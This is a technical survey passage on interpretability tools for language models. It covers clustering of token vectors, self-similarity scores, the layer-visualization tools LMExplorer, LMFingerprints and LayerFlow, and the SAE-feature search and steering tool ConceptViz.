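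Coverage is the share of tokens placed in a cluster rather than treated as noise. The median was 44.7%, and coverage fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones. K-means and Ward's method don't show this variation because they put every token in a cluster, however poorly it fits. In Berger's charts, a word on the edge of a cluster counts as much as one at its centre.

A token's vector can still be meaningful if the token is classed as noise. A pattern with only 40 examples in the sample can't form a cluster, and the preference for small clusters excludes tokens that lie between two dense groups.

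Specht and colleagues attribute the fall in coverage to the richer structure of later layers, which is harder to capture. Repeated words may also play a part. In English text, the *r*-th most common word makes up very roughly 0.1/*r* of all words. In a sample of 100,000 words, the 200 most common would each occur at least 50 times and together make up about 59% of the sample. A word's vectors are still much alike in early layers, so each of these words could form its own cluster. This alone would give a coverage close to the observed 65%. In later layers, context makes a word's vectors differ more, so some of these clusters would break up. This explanation is an inference, which could be tested by counting how many early clusters contain only occurrences of a single word.

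Specht and colleagues had another language model, Mistral Small, classify the clusters of two of the models as semantic, syntactic or mixed. Over all layers together, the shares were:

| Model | Clusters | Semantic (%) | Syntactic (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9,398 | 45.7 | 45.1 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11,496 | 39.8 | 53.2 | 7.0 |

The share of syntactic clusters stayed fairly high through the first half of Llama's layers and the first two-thirds of Qwen's, then fell as mixed clusters increased. The paper's summary describes most of the network as "syntax-dominated", which fits Qwen better than Llama, where semantic clusters were slightly more common overall.

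These figures look very different from Dalvi and colleagues' single syntactic label, but the two studies define "syntactic" differently. Specht and colleagues also use it for word forms, punctuation, formatting and pieces of words, and they kept closed-class words. Their shares are fractions of clusters rather than tokens, so a cluster of 50 tokens counts as much as one of 5,000, and noise tokens are excluded.

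Mistral received up to 20 of a cluster's most frequent tokens, ten predicted next tokens and four example contexts. It didn't receive the layer number, so its labels couldn't simply reflect the common belief that early layers handle grammar. But each context ended at the token being labeled, and the software kept only the first 200 characters. In a long sentence, this removed the words closest to the token, which are often the most informative about its grammatical role. Specht and colleagues call the labels hypotheses for inspection and don't report having people check them.

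They mainly aimed to compare clusterings across layers or models. They checked whether the same pairs of tokens were grouped together in both clusterings, which avoids having to match clusters one by one. By this measure, Qwen models of different sizes were much more similar to each other than to Llama.

They also matched individual clusters between two training stages of one model. One of the closest matches paired a cluster labelled "Name beginnings" with one labelled "Equality symbols". At least one label may be wrong, but the similarity measure could also be misleading. It averages over all pairs of tokens, most of which lie outside any two small clusters, so small clusters can look similar even if they share no tokens.

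### How the set-up shapes the patterns

These studies make quite different choices before anyone looks at a cluster. The table also includes Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), who compared clustering methods in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*:

| Study | Method | Clusters per layer | Words removed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger | k-means | 50 | None |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Ward | 1,000 | Closed-class words, words occurring once or over 10 times |
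| Hawasly and colleagues | k-means, Ward | 600 | None in the main k-means runs |
| Sharma and colleagues | k-means | 350 | Tokens occurring over 15,000 times |
| Specht and colleagues | UMAP and HDBSCAN | Roughly 300 | None |

Nobody has a reliable way to choose the number of clusters. One common method is to plot the total squared distance against the number of clusters and look for an elbow, a bend after which adding clusters barely reduces the distance. Another is the silhouette score, which compares how close each vector is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. Dalvi and colleagues found both methods unreliable, and Sharma and colleagues saw no clear elbow. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters to avoid having many with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words.

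There may be no single right number of clusters. Three-quarters of the sibling pairs made sense when combined, which suggests that BERT's groups nest inside larger ones. Further merging would have put percentages and sums of money into one cluster of decimals. Berger's 50 clusters would probably also combine them, although none of these studies ran both settings on the same text.

The 90% rule is not enough on its own, because it favours small clusters. If every token had its own cluster, every cluster would match its token's part of speech perfectly. Hawasly and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only clusters with more than five different words. They also reported how many known categories had at least one matching cluster, which they call coverage (unrelated to the coverage of Specht and colleagues).

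Removing frequent words can greatly reduce the share of part-of-speech tags that match a cluster. Sharma and colleagues removed them because symbols such as "{" and ";" produced huge, uninformative clusters. When Hawasly and colleagues removed words with fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 occurrences from their data for Llama 2, the share of tags with a matching cluster fell from 55.6% to 28.9%. Part of this drop is probably unavoidable, because nearly all determiners are very frequent, and no cluster can match their tag once they are removed. Such a filter would also remove patterns involving "the" or "of", though not Berger's pattern of adjectives before nouns.

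The evidence on clustering methods is mixed. Using the same data from a BERT model trained further on part-of-speech tagging, Hawasly and colleagues found that 60.2% of k-means clusters matched a tag at a 95% threshold, compared with 47.8% of Ward clusters. K-means also handled 906,000 vectors in under 14 GB of memory, while Ward's method needed 450 GB for 245,000. But the extra training pushes the model's vectors towards the categories used for scoring, so this result may not carry over to unexpected groups in an ordinary model. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead describe hierarchical clusters as coherent and k-means clusters as potentially less so.

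K-means also tends to produce clusters of similar size, which suits language poorly because a few words are very common and most are rare. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) found this problem in recorded speech, where bottom-up clustering methods recovered distinct words better. If the same holds for BERT's vectors, k-means would tend to split the occurrences of a common word such as "the" across several clusters and group unrelated rare words together. Berger's tool would then make "the" look more dependent on context than it is, and would show the clusters of unrelated words first because it ranks clusters by their number of distinct words.

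## LMExplorer, LMFingerprints and LayerFlow: following words through a model's layers

Berger's tool shows one layer at a time, and which words it groups together depends on how many clusters the user asks for. Rita Sevastjanova, Mennatallah El-Assady and their co-authors built three tools that show all of a model's layers together. LMExplorer (2021) and LMFingerprints (2022) score the vectors without clustering them first. LayerFlow (2025) does cluster them, draws the clusters on flat maps, and includes features that help users judge how far to trust those maps.

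### Self-similarity

The main score in this line of work comes from Ethayarajh. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences. Cosine similarity compares directions. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If a word occurs *n* times and its vectors in some layer are $h_1, \dots, h_n$, then

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \ne j} \cos(h_j, h_k).$$

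Suppose each vector had two numbers and "bank" occurred three times. Its vectors are (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) in sentences about money and (0.6, 0.8) in a sentence about a river. The two money uses have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the river use has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 with them. The average of the three similarities is 0.79. A layer that ignored context would give 1, so a lower score means context changes the word's vector more.

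The raw self-similarity score can mislead because a model's vectors usually lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated words have similar vectors. If two random words have an average similarity of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's own vectors are less alike than those of random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random-word average for each layer. The correction is large for GPT-2, where the average is about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in layer 12. After the subtraction, GPT-2's last layer, which would otherwise seem to ignore context, is almost as context-specific as the score allows.

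An average also doesn't show how the vectors are arranged. If a word has two uses in each of two senses, with similarities of 1 within a sense and 0.4 across senses, its self-similarity is 0.6. A word with no distinct senses has the same score if its vectors all have a similarity of 0.6 to each other. The score also depends on how often each sense occurs in the text. With ten occurrences and the same similarities within and across senses, a word split evenly between its two senses scores 0.67, and one with a nine-to-one split scores 0.88.

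### LMExplorer: a stack of 12 maps

In *Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics* (2021), Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues used LMExplorer to study self-similarity in BERT. The tool draws a two-dimensional map of each layer, stacks the maps from layer 1 at the top to layer 12 at the bottom, and joins each word's points with a line. A point can stand for one occurrence of a word or for the average of all its occurrences. Hovering over a word highlights its path through the layers and shows the sentences it appears in.

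Ordinary UMAP might rotate or flip one layer's map relative to the next, so the lines would sweep across the screen even if every word had kept its neighbours. To prevent this, LMExplorer uses AlignedUMAP, a variant that anchors each map to the one before it. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, solve the same problem by fitting a single PCA to the pooled points of the two layers they compare, so both maps share the same axes. They use the maps only as illustrations and measure how well senses separate using the full vectors.

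LMExplorer colours each point by its word's self-similarity and draws words with unusually high or low scores as rectangles. A plot beside each map shows how the scores are distributed, and the user can brush a range of scores to highlight the matching words. Another chart has a column for each word and a row for each layer. Clicking a column finds words whose 12 scores follow a similar pattern. This search also uses cosine similarity, so it ignores the overall level of the scores. A word whose score falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.6 perfectly matches one whose score falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.4.

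### Senses, contexts and the word "yesterday"

Ethayarajh had noticed that words such as "the", "of" and "to" have some of the lowest self-similarities, although they don't have several unrelated meanings as "bank" does. The explanation offered was that a word's vectors vary because it appears in varied contexts, and not because it has many senses. Sevastjanova and colleagues examined this idea with 496 words from 800 news sentences. They judged whether each of several groups of words has varied senses and whether it appears in contexts with varied meanings, then compared these judgements with BERT's scores:

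| Word group | Varied senses | Varied contexts | Self-similarity in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms ("set") | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Words with one meaning ("tsunami") | No | No | High |
| Time adverbs ("yesterday", "now") | No | Yes | Mostly medium |
| Modal verbs ("must"), quantifiers ("every") | Yes | Yes | Mostly medium |
| Prepositions ("of", "in") | Yes | Yes | Low from the middle layers on |
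| Articles ("the", "a") | No | Yes | Falls from medium towards low |

Articles show that the number of senses can't be the whole explanation. Time adverbs are evidence against variety of context as the explanation, since "yesterday" fits into a sentence about almost anything, yet its vectors change only moderately. Even together, the two factors don't fully explain the scores, because prepositions and modal verbs have the same entries in the middle columns, but only prepositions have low scores. Sevastjanova and colleagues suggest that prepositions may be more closely tied to the meaning of the words they introduce, and leave this for future work.

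The case against senses is stronger than the case against context, because few people would say that "the" has more meanings than "tsunami". For context, the researchers judged for themselves whether each group's contexts were varied, and recorded only "yes" or "no". "Yesterday" may well appear in a narrower range of news sentences than "the" does. Measuring the variety of the actual sentences, for example by comparing the words around each occurrence, would have given a firmer answer. Sevastjanova and colleagues also warn that the scores depend on word frequency and may differ in another corpus.

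They also conclude that BERT fails to capture words that are part function word and part content word, such as modals and time adverbs, but this doesn't follow from the scores. "Yesterday" has one meaning, so a fairly stable vector may represent it well. To show a failure, they would need a task in which BERT makes mistakes because the vector changes too little.

The findings come from the researchers' own exploration, and the paper reports no study with other users. The tool did reproduce a known result, that average self-similarity falls from layer to layer.

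### LMFingerprints: how much a vector changes, and towards what

Self-similarity measures how much context changes a vector but not what information the context adds. LMFingerprints, which Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues (2022) built with computational linguists, therefore has two families of scores.

The scores for the degree of contextualization compare vectors. Besides self-similarity, they include a word's similarity to the other words in its sentence, to its nearest neighbours, and to a baseline such as its vector in layer 0 or its vector when the model receives the word alone. Another score is the number of different words among the neighbours.

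The scores for the type of contextualization look at what a word has in common with its nearest neighbours in a given layer:

| The neighbours have | Example |
|---|---|
| A similar meaning in WordNet | "girl" and "woman" |
| The same type of name | "Germany" and "Italy" |
| The same part of speech | "drive" and "walk" |
| The same part of speech just before or after them | "sunny day" and "good weather" |
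| A similar spelling | "drive" and "driver" |
| The same position in the sentence | Two words that each come fourth |
| The same sentence as their source | "New" and "York" in one sentence |

For instance, if seven of the ten nearest neighbours of an occurrence of "walk" are verbs, its part-of-speech score is 0.7. The tool averages these scores over all occurrences of a word or over the whole corpus. Unlike a probe, this method needs no training, but someone still has to think of each property in advance.

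The tool excludes other occurrences of the same word from the neighbours, because they would otherwise fill the list. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, confirm that this problem occurs in newer models. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of a noun's closest neighbours were the same noun in other sentences. In samples with many different nouns, the share fell to between 20% and 40% by the final layers. Excluding these occurrences makes the scores informative, but an early-layer "neighbour" may then be fairly far away, beyond a dense group of identical words.

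The results appear in four linked views. The overview gives each model a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each score. Each cell has a circle showing how the layer ranks on that score among the model's 12 layers. Ranks make it easy to see where a property peaks, but they can make a trivial difference look as important as a large one. Users can click on a column to see the actual values. They can also open a circular chart that arranges all the words by part of speech, with one line per layer. From there, they can see a word's neighbours in each layer and the sentences that contain it.

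### Six models compared

Sevastjanova and colleagues compared six 12-layer models on about 12,000 tokens each, from the collections of news sentences they used for LMExplorer. BERT and its multilingual version were the most alike. In their early layers, a word's neighbours had similar spellings and meanings. In the middle layers, neighbours were more often the same type of name or had the same kind of word next to them. In the upper layers, the words of a sentence became more similar to each other.

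The other models differed. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure, words from the same sentence moved closer together in the middle layers instead. XLM had the strongest traces of word position. In XLNet, which combines features of BERT and GPT-2, neighbours tended to come from the same sentence and less often shared a meaning or part of speech. In GPT-2, the neighbours of "York" in "New York city" were "Jersey", "Angeles" and "Francisco", whereas in BERT they were "New" and "city". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can't use "city" when representing "York". But it has already processed "New", so direction explains only part of the difference. Another likely reason is that GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word, and names like these have similar continuations.

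Anisotropy complicates these comparisons. Sevastjanova and colleagues note that GPT-2's vectors are nearly all alike in layer 12, but they don't describe subtracting a baseline as Ethayarajh did. XLNet's self-similarity is highest in its upper layers, which could mean that context matters less there or just that all its vectors move closer together. For BERT, the two approaches give conflicting results. After subtracting the baseline, Ethayarajh found that words in the same sentence generally grow less similar in the upper layers, except at layer 12. The neighbour-based scores are safer here because they depend on which words are closest, not how close they are. They do show BERT's upper layers bringing together words from the same sentence, at least for function words.

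Numbers were among the most weakly contextualized words. Even in BERT's layer 11, the neighbours of years are still mostly numbers. The stable vectors of years may explain the dates that one of Berger's students found. Part of the reason for this stability may be that years appear in similar phrases, such as "in 1998", so their contexts differ little. The finding doesn't mean that BERT ignores the words around a number, because a part-of-speech score can't detect differences among numbers, such as Dalvi and colleagues' split between percentages and sums of money.

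### Why stopwords change so much

Stopwords are very common words, such as "the" and "of", that many programs discard before analysing a text. In BERT's early layers, their vectors are mostly near those of other function words. By layer 11, they are more often near those of nouns and verbs from the same sentence, and the shift is clearest for determiners such as "a". Sevastjanova and colleagues infer that the stopwords' vectors come to carry information about the sentence's meaning. If so, an explanation of a model's decision that gives "the" a high weight may be more reasonable than it seems. They say this needs further experiments.

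In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with a different method on newer models. They combined a token's vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the result. A better reconstruction implies that the token's vectors contain more context. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners and punctuation gave the best reconstructions, and nouns were among the worst. This is good support for the LMFingerprints finding because the method doesn't rely on neighbours or cosine similarity.

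Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted such words from test questions. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 36.5% when they deleted stopwords and to 41.5% when they deleted only articles. When GPT-4o removed only the stopwords and punctuation it classified as unnecessary for the meaning, accuracy was 40.3%. These drops are weaker evidence that stopwords store context, because deleting words leaves unusual, less grammatical text, which could lower accuracy even if stopwords stored nothing. A more direct test would keep the text and alter only the stopwords' vectors.

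### How LMFingerprints was evaluated

Sevastjanova and colleagues first compared the scores for BERT with results from earlier probes. Both showed spelling and word position most strongly in the early layers. They also agreed on sentence structure, since neighbours with the same surrounding parts of speech were most common in layers 6 to 9, where probes recover structure best. The score for part of speech peaked in layers 3 and 4. This agrees with one set of probes, but those of Liu and colleagues did best in the middle layers. The score for meaning was highest in the early layers, while some probes had suggested the upper layers. The matches on spelling, position and structure are more convincing than the one on part of speech, because a new score can easily agree with one of several conflicting results.

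Two postdoctoral researchers in computational linguistics then explored the tool informally, without set questions that had known answers, and described what they saw. The case studies of numbers and stopwords came out of these sessions. The researchers found the overview simple and effective but said the circular chart took some getting used to. The team had designed the tool with computational linguists over several rounds of feedback, so the sessions give little evidence of how a newcomer would manage.

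### What goes wrong when vectors become dots

Users of LMExplorer's maps cannot tell whether two dots are close together because their vectors are. A flat map can place distant points close together, making them false neighbours, or separate nearby points, making them missing neighbours. For example, a lamp directly above two balls held at different heights casts their shadows on the same spot, even if the balls are far apart. A world map cut along the Pacific puts eastern Siberia and Alaska at opposite edges, although they nearly touch. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) notes that most quality measures combine the two errors, although users may want to check them separately.

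*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) shows that in many cases no map with a fixed, small number of dimensions can keep neighbours close and everything else apart, so a better algorithm won't remove the problem.

Even the gaps between groups can be misleading. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove that t-SNE can draw the same map for strongly separated groups and for barely separated ones, because adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't affect the result. Suppose points are 1 unit apart within a group and 3 units apart across groups, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 109, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but t-SNE can still draw two clearly separate groups.

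### LayerFlow's five aids

LayerFlow places the maps side by side and draws the paths between them as flowing bands, so users can see groups of words merge and split. Users can choose PCA, UMAP or AlignedUMAP, or compare two of them. Sevastjanova and colleagues also offer five ways to check the maps.

The tool clusters the words twice, once by their positions on the map and once by their full vectors, and can draw an outline, or hull, around each cluster. If the two sets of hulls agree, the groups on the map probably exist in the data. If the hull of a full-vector cluster stretches over several groups on the map, this suggests that the map has split the cluster, although a single outlier can also stretch a hull. The tool uses the silhouette score to choose the clustering rule and the number of clusters separately for each layer, so the hulls may change from one layer to the next because the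 rule changed.

**Pairwise distances.** LayerFlow draws two grids showing the distance between every two words, one for the map and one for the full vectors. Close pairs are dark blue and distant ones are yellow. It reorders the rows so that similar words sit together, which makes a cluster show up as a dark block. A block that appears only in the full-vector grid is a group that the map splits up. The grids don't depend on the clustering algorithm's boundaries, but they take up a lot of space.

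**Cluster summaries.** Each cluster gets a label for its most common feature, such as a part of speech, a type of name or a nearby phrase. A bar beside the label shows its certainty:

$$\text{certainty} = \left(\frac{\text{items with the label in the cluster}}{\text{items with the label on the map}}\right)^2 \left(\frac{\text{items with the label in the cluster}}{\text{items in the cluster}}\right)^2.$$

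If 15 of a cluster's 20 words are nouns and the map has no other nouns, the certainty is 0.56. If the map has 60 nouns in total, the certainty drops to 0.04. The formula gives higher scores to labels that are unique to one cluster. If two clusters contain only nouns and each holds half of the map's nouns, each scores only 0.25, even though "noun" describes every word in both.

**Quality measures.** The tool can colour words by any of ten measures of distortion, two of them new. For a word whose full-vector cluster has *n* members, the new measures find the *n* − 1 words closest to it on the map, following a network of shortest links between the dots. The false positive rate is the share of words outside the cluster that wrongly appear on this list. The false negative rate is the share of the cluster's other members that are missing from it. The list is as long as the number of other members,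 so every wrong word on it means one missing member. The two rates differ only in what they divide by, and cluster size can change them drastically. Here are two cases on a map of 100 words:

| | Small cluster | Large cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster | 10 | 95 |
| Wrong words on the list | 3 of 9 | 3 of 94 |
| False positive rate | 3/90 = 3% | 3/5 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 3/9 = 33% | 3/94 = 3% |

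The map places almost every word in the large cluster correctly, yet the false positive rate for that cluster looks very bad. A random map would score about 95% for the large cluster and 9% for the small one. Comparing the rate across layers is therefore risky when cluster sizes change.

The tool draws nearest-neighbour links, which are lines on the map from each word to the words whose full vectors are closest to its own. Short lines mean the map has kept neighbours together, and long lines between groups show where it has separated them. These links are probably the easiest aid to read, and they require no clustering.

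All five aids describe one map at a time, but UMAP and t-SNE can give a different map on each run. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) proposes making many maps and taking their median. Some maps are very stable but show only noise, so it also suggests slightly altering the data before each run. A word can also belong between two groups, such as a use of "bank" that could mean either the building or the company, but a single dot can only go in one place. In *When One Point Is Not Enough*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) let such an item appear as several dots, one in each neighbourhood.

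### Strike, cell, post and active

One computational linguist tried LayerFlow over a video call. After a ten-minute introduction, the linguist explored BERT's vectors for "strike", "cell" and "post" while thinking aloud.

For "strike", the neighbour links showed that PCA had placed many close pairs in different groups. AlignedUMAP's three distinct groups, including one for hunger strikes, fitted the full vectors better. For "cell", PCA did well. Its first direction separated mobile phones from the other senses, and in some early layers its second separated biological cells from prison cells. AlignedUMAP's map had poor quality scores, but the linguist saw that it had kept the senses apart and the clustering algorithm had wrongly merged them. Without the second map, a user might have rejected a good projection.

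These sense labels came from GlossBERT, an automatic labeller built on BERT. If BERT represents an unusual use of "cell" badly, GlossBERT may well mislabel it in the same way. Agreement between the labels and the groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with human labels would be.

"Post" was the hardest case. In the early layers, the full vectors were so similar that the clustering algorithm put nearly all of them in one cluster, while AlignedUMAP split them into several groups based on small differences. The false positive rate was high, as expected for large clusters even when the map is decent. But the neighbour links also showed that many words were in different groups from their closest neighbours, so the map was poor. The linguist concluded that judging a map requires using several aids together.

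Sevastjanova and colleagues also used "active" to check the tool against earlier findings. In BERT's middle layers, uses before a noun ("active volcano") formed one group and uses after a linking verb ("is still active") formed another. The neighbour links confirmed that only one or two words were out of place. This separation by position, though shown here for only one word, makes it more likely that Berger's supposed cluster of adjectives also reflected position.

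Seeing every layer may be even more useful for newer models. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) examines ambiguous words in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models. According to Marques and colleagues' summary, the vectors for a word's two senses are furthest apart in the middle layers and move closer again towards the end, even though the models' predictions continue to diverge. Someone who looked only at the last layer might conclude that the model had confused the senses.

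Three specialists in visual analytics also gave feedback on LayerFlow in interviews. All three preferred the flowing bands to plain lines, and they valued having several aids. The experts found the quality measures among the hardest parts to interpret and wanted to see which neighbours produced a given score. The linguist suggested turning on all the aids at the start and letting users remove those they don't need, because users who trust a map have no reason to look for its faults.

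LayerFlow's examples have at most about 150 points per layer, which is enough to study one ambiguous word but not to survey a book. Berger's tool has at least 75,000 vectors. *TopoAlign* (2026), a later tool for comparing layers and models, draws summary graphs of connected groups instead of individual dots. It too has had only preliminary feedback from experts.

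## ConceptViz: finding and testing features of a large language model

ConceptViz starts from a concept, such as plants or superheroes, whereas LayerFlow follows a chosen word through a model's layers. ConceptViz helps the user find SAE features that respond to the concept. The user can then strengthen or weaken a feature while the model generates text and see whether the output changes as expected. Li, Wen and colleagues presented the tool at the IEEE VIS conference in November 2025 and describe it in *ConceptViz* (2025).

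### From one cluster to a hundred features

The examples use Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per vector. Li and colleagues took their SAEs from a public collection by Google DeepMind, described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). They used one SAE per layer, each with 16,384 features, for a total of 425,984.

Each feature in these SAEs has its own threshold. If the encoder computes a value $u_i$ for feature *i*, the feature's activation is

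$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta_i$ is a positive number learned in training. Nothing fixes how many features pass their thresholds, so the count varies from token to token. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists an average of about 124 active features per token for its layer 4 SAE. For Neuronpedia's layer 6 SAE, the figure is about 70. Part of this difference may be a matter of choice, since Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs for each layer, some sparser than others.

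ConceptViz begins with a search because Berger's charts would not work if each occurrence had about 124 features instead of one cluster. A word's membership shares would no longer add up to 1, because a single occurrence would count towards many features. Phrases would overlap, since a run of tokens that share one feature can begin in the middle of a run that shares another. Two neighbouring tokens with 124 active features each would produce 15,376 ordered pairs, and a grid of every feature against every other would have 268 million cells.

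### Identification: from a query to a layer

Li and colleagues divide the work into three stages, with two views for each:

| Stage | View | What the user does there |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Concept Query | Describes a concept and refines the wording |
| Identification | SAE Discovery | Chooses a layer |
| Interpretation | Feature Explorer | Browses a map of the layer's features |
| Interpretation | Feature Details | Checks what one feature responds to |
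| Validation | Input Activation | Tests the feature on new text |
| Validation | Output Steering | Changes the feature's strength and reads the output |

ConceptViz finds features by comparing the user's query with a short explanation of each feature. The explanations come from Neuronpedia, and GPT-4o-mini wrote them after reading the passages that activate each feature most. An embedding model from OpenAI turns the query and each explanation into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and ConceptViz ranks the features by the cosine similarity between their explanations and the query. The Concept Query View charts the similarities of the top 2,000 features, and GPT-4o suggests better wordings of the query.

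To recommend a layer, the tool counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 best-matching features come from each layer. It ranks the layers on each count and averages the three ranks. This favors layers that do well on all three counts. For example, a layer that ranks third every time has a better average than one that ranks first, fourth and seventh, which averages 4. The top-10 ranking is coarse because ten features can come from at most ten layers, so at least 16 of the 26 layers tie at zero.

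The ranking also measures how well explanations match a query, which isn't quite the same as how well a layer represents a concept. If GPT-4o-mini described a layer's plant features badly, that layer would rank low.

### Interpretation: a map of explanations and a matrix to check them

The Feature Explorer View shows the chosen layer's features on a two-dimensional map, with the query as a red pin and the best matches highlighted. Li and colleagues build this map from the explanations too, so UMAP places two features close together if GPT-4o-mini described them similarly, even if their directions in the model differ. Ward's method then groups the explanations into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far the user zooms in. Each cluster gets a label made of words that are common in its explanations but rare in other clusters'.

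Clicking on a feature opens the Feature Details View. One panel lists the words the model would favour most and least if the feature's direction reached the output unchanged. This list is only a rough guide for features in early layers, because many later layers still process the vector.

The other panel, the activation-similarity matrix, shows how well the explanation matches the feature's behaviour. For each passage in a sample, ConceptViz records the feature's highest activation on any token and computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the explanation. The matrix plots each passage by its rank on the two measures, with similarity increasing to the right and activation increasing upwards. If the explanation is good, the passages that activate the feature most should also be closest in meaning to the explanation, so the points should lie near the diagonal.

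Five invented passages show how this works for the explanation "references to plants". Rank 1 is the highest:

| Passage | Activation rank | Similarity rank | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plant twice a week | 1 | 1 | Diagonal |
| The plant laid off 300 workers | 2 | 4 | Upper left |
| These plants need full sun | 3 | 3 | Diagonal |
| Ferns and moss cover the forest floor | 4 | 2 | Lower right |
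| The court adjourned at noon | 5 | 5 | Diagonal |

The passage in the upper left activates the feature strongly although it has little to do with vegetation, so the explanation is incomplete. The passage in the lower right is about vegetation but barely activates the feature, so the explanation is also too broad. Together, they suggest that the feature responds to the word "plant". The user can select a region of the matrix to see the tokens with the highest activations in its passages, then open the full sentences.

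Li and colleagues adapted the similarity measure from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), which checked several ways of scoring explanations against human ratings. Scores based on embeddings had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ratings. The best method, in which a language model judges whether the right tokens are marked in a passage, reached 0.69. A point off the diagonal may therefore reflect a poor similarity score rather than a poor explanation. One likely cause is that the embedding reflects the whole passage, which can be 128 tokens long, while the activation may come from a single word.

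Users can also miss a common fault in explanations when they rely on the matrix. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from the strongest examples fit those examples well but often fail on weaker activations. Suppose a feature responds strongly to plants and weakly to furniture, and the explanation mentions only plants. The furniture passages then rank low on both activation and similarity, so they fall on the diagonal, where the two measures appear to agree. To catch this, users would also have to read some of the passages in the lower left corner.

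### Validation: testing a feature on new text and changing its strength

In the Input Activation View, the user types any text and sees how strongly the feature responds to each token. The user can also select tokens to find other features that are highly active on them.

The Output Steering View changes the model's computation. As the model continues a prompt, the tool adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the vectors in that layer:

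$$h \leftarrow h + s\,d_f.$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature *f*, and *s* is a strength the user sets. A positive *s* raises the feature and a negative one lowers it. The view shows continuations at several strengths side by side.

A co-occurrence count can't provide causal evidence. Berger's grid would show the same spike for adjectives before nouns whether or not BERT used the distinction in its predictions. Steering keeps the prompt the same and changes only the vectors, so if the text repeatedly shifts towards plants, the change to the vectors caused the shift. Belinkov found that probes lack this kind of evidence.

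The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B with a layer 22 feature for hair, starting from the prompt "She saw". Weak steering had no visible effect, medium steering produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair, and strong steering made the model repeat "hair" over and over.

A feature can also fail to steer the model even when its explanation is correct. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which make the model more likely to produce particular words. In the first half of the layers, most of the features they sampled detected input and had almost no direct effect on the output. In the last third, the pattern reversed. A layer 8 feature that responded to the word "primary" had no effect at low and medium steering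 strengths, but at a high strength it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A failed steering test in an early layer is therefore weak evidence against an explanation.

A high rank also doesn't ensure that a feature will steer well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) ranked features by statistical measures of importance and found that steering with more of the top-ranked ones didn't consistently improve the results.

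Reading a few continuations also leaves room for wishful interpretation. Paulo and colleagues propose a score for this. A language model judges how probable the explanation *e* is after reading steered text, and again after reading ordinary text from the same prompt:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(e \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(e \mid \text{ordinary text})\big].$$

They compared features only when the pushes changed the model's predictions by the same amount, because any strong enough push has an obvious effect. Real features with their own explanations scored higher than both controls, an untrained SAE and randomly assigned explanations. In ConceptViz, users make the comparison by eye, and Li and colleagues don't describe a random direction to compare with.

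Lowering a feature is also difficult because an SAE feature's activation can't fall below zero. If the feature is inactive on a token, a negative *s* removes nothing and pushes the vector in a direction the feature never moves it in normal use. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a cleaner test that subtracts exactly $z_f d_f$, the feature's contribution. This test shows whether the model relies on the feature in ordinary text, whereas raising a feature shows only what effect adding its direction can have.

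### The feature for "plant"

In the first usage scenario, the user types "plant". ConceptViz suggests "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture", and the user accepts because more features match this wording closely. The new wording excludes the factory sense of "plant". It also resembles the way GPT-4o-mini phrases its explanations, which may explain some of the improvement.

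The best matches are concentrated in the early layers, and the user picks layer 4. On the map, the user zooms in from a broad scientific region to a group about food, then to smaller groups, including one about the environment. The environment group contains feature 983, which has the explanation "references to plants and plant-related topics". The Feature Details View lists "plant", "plants" and "planted" among its associated words.

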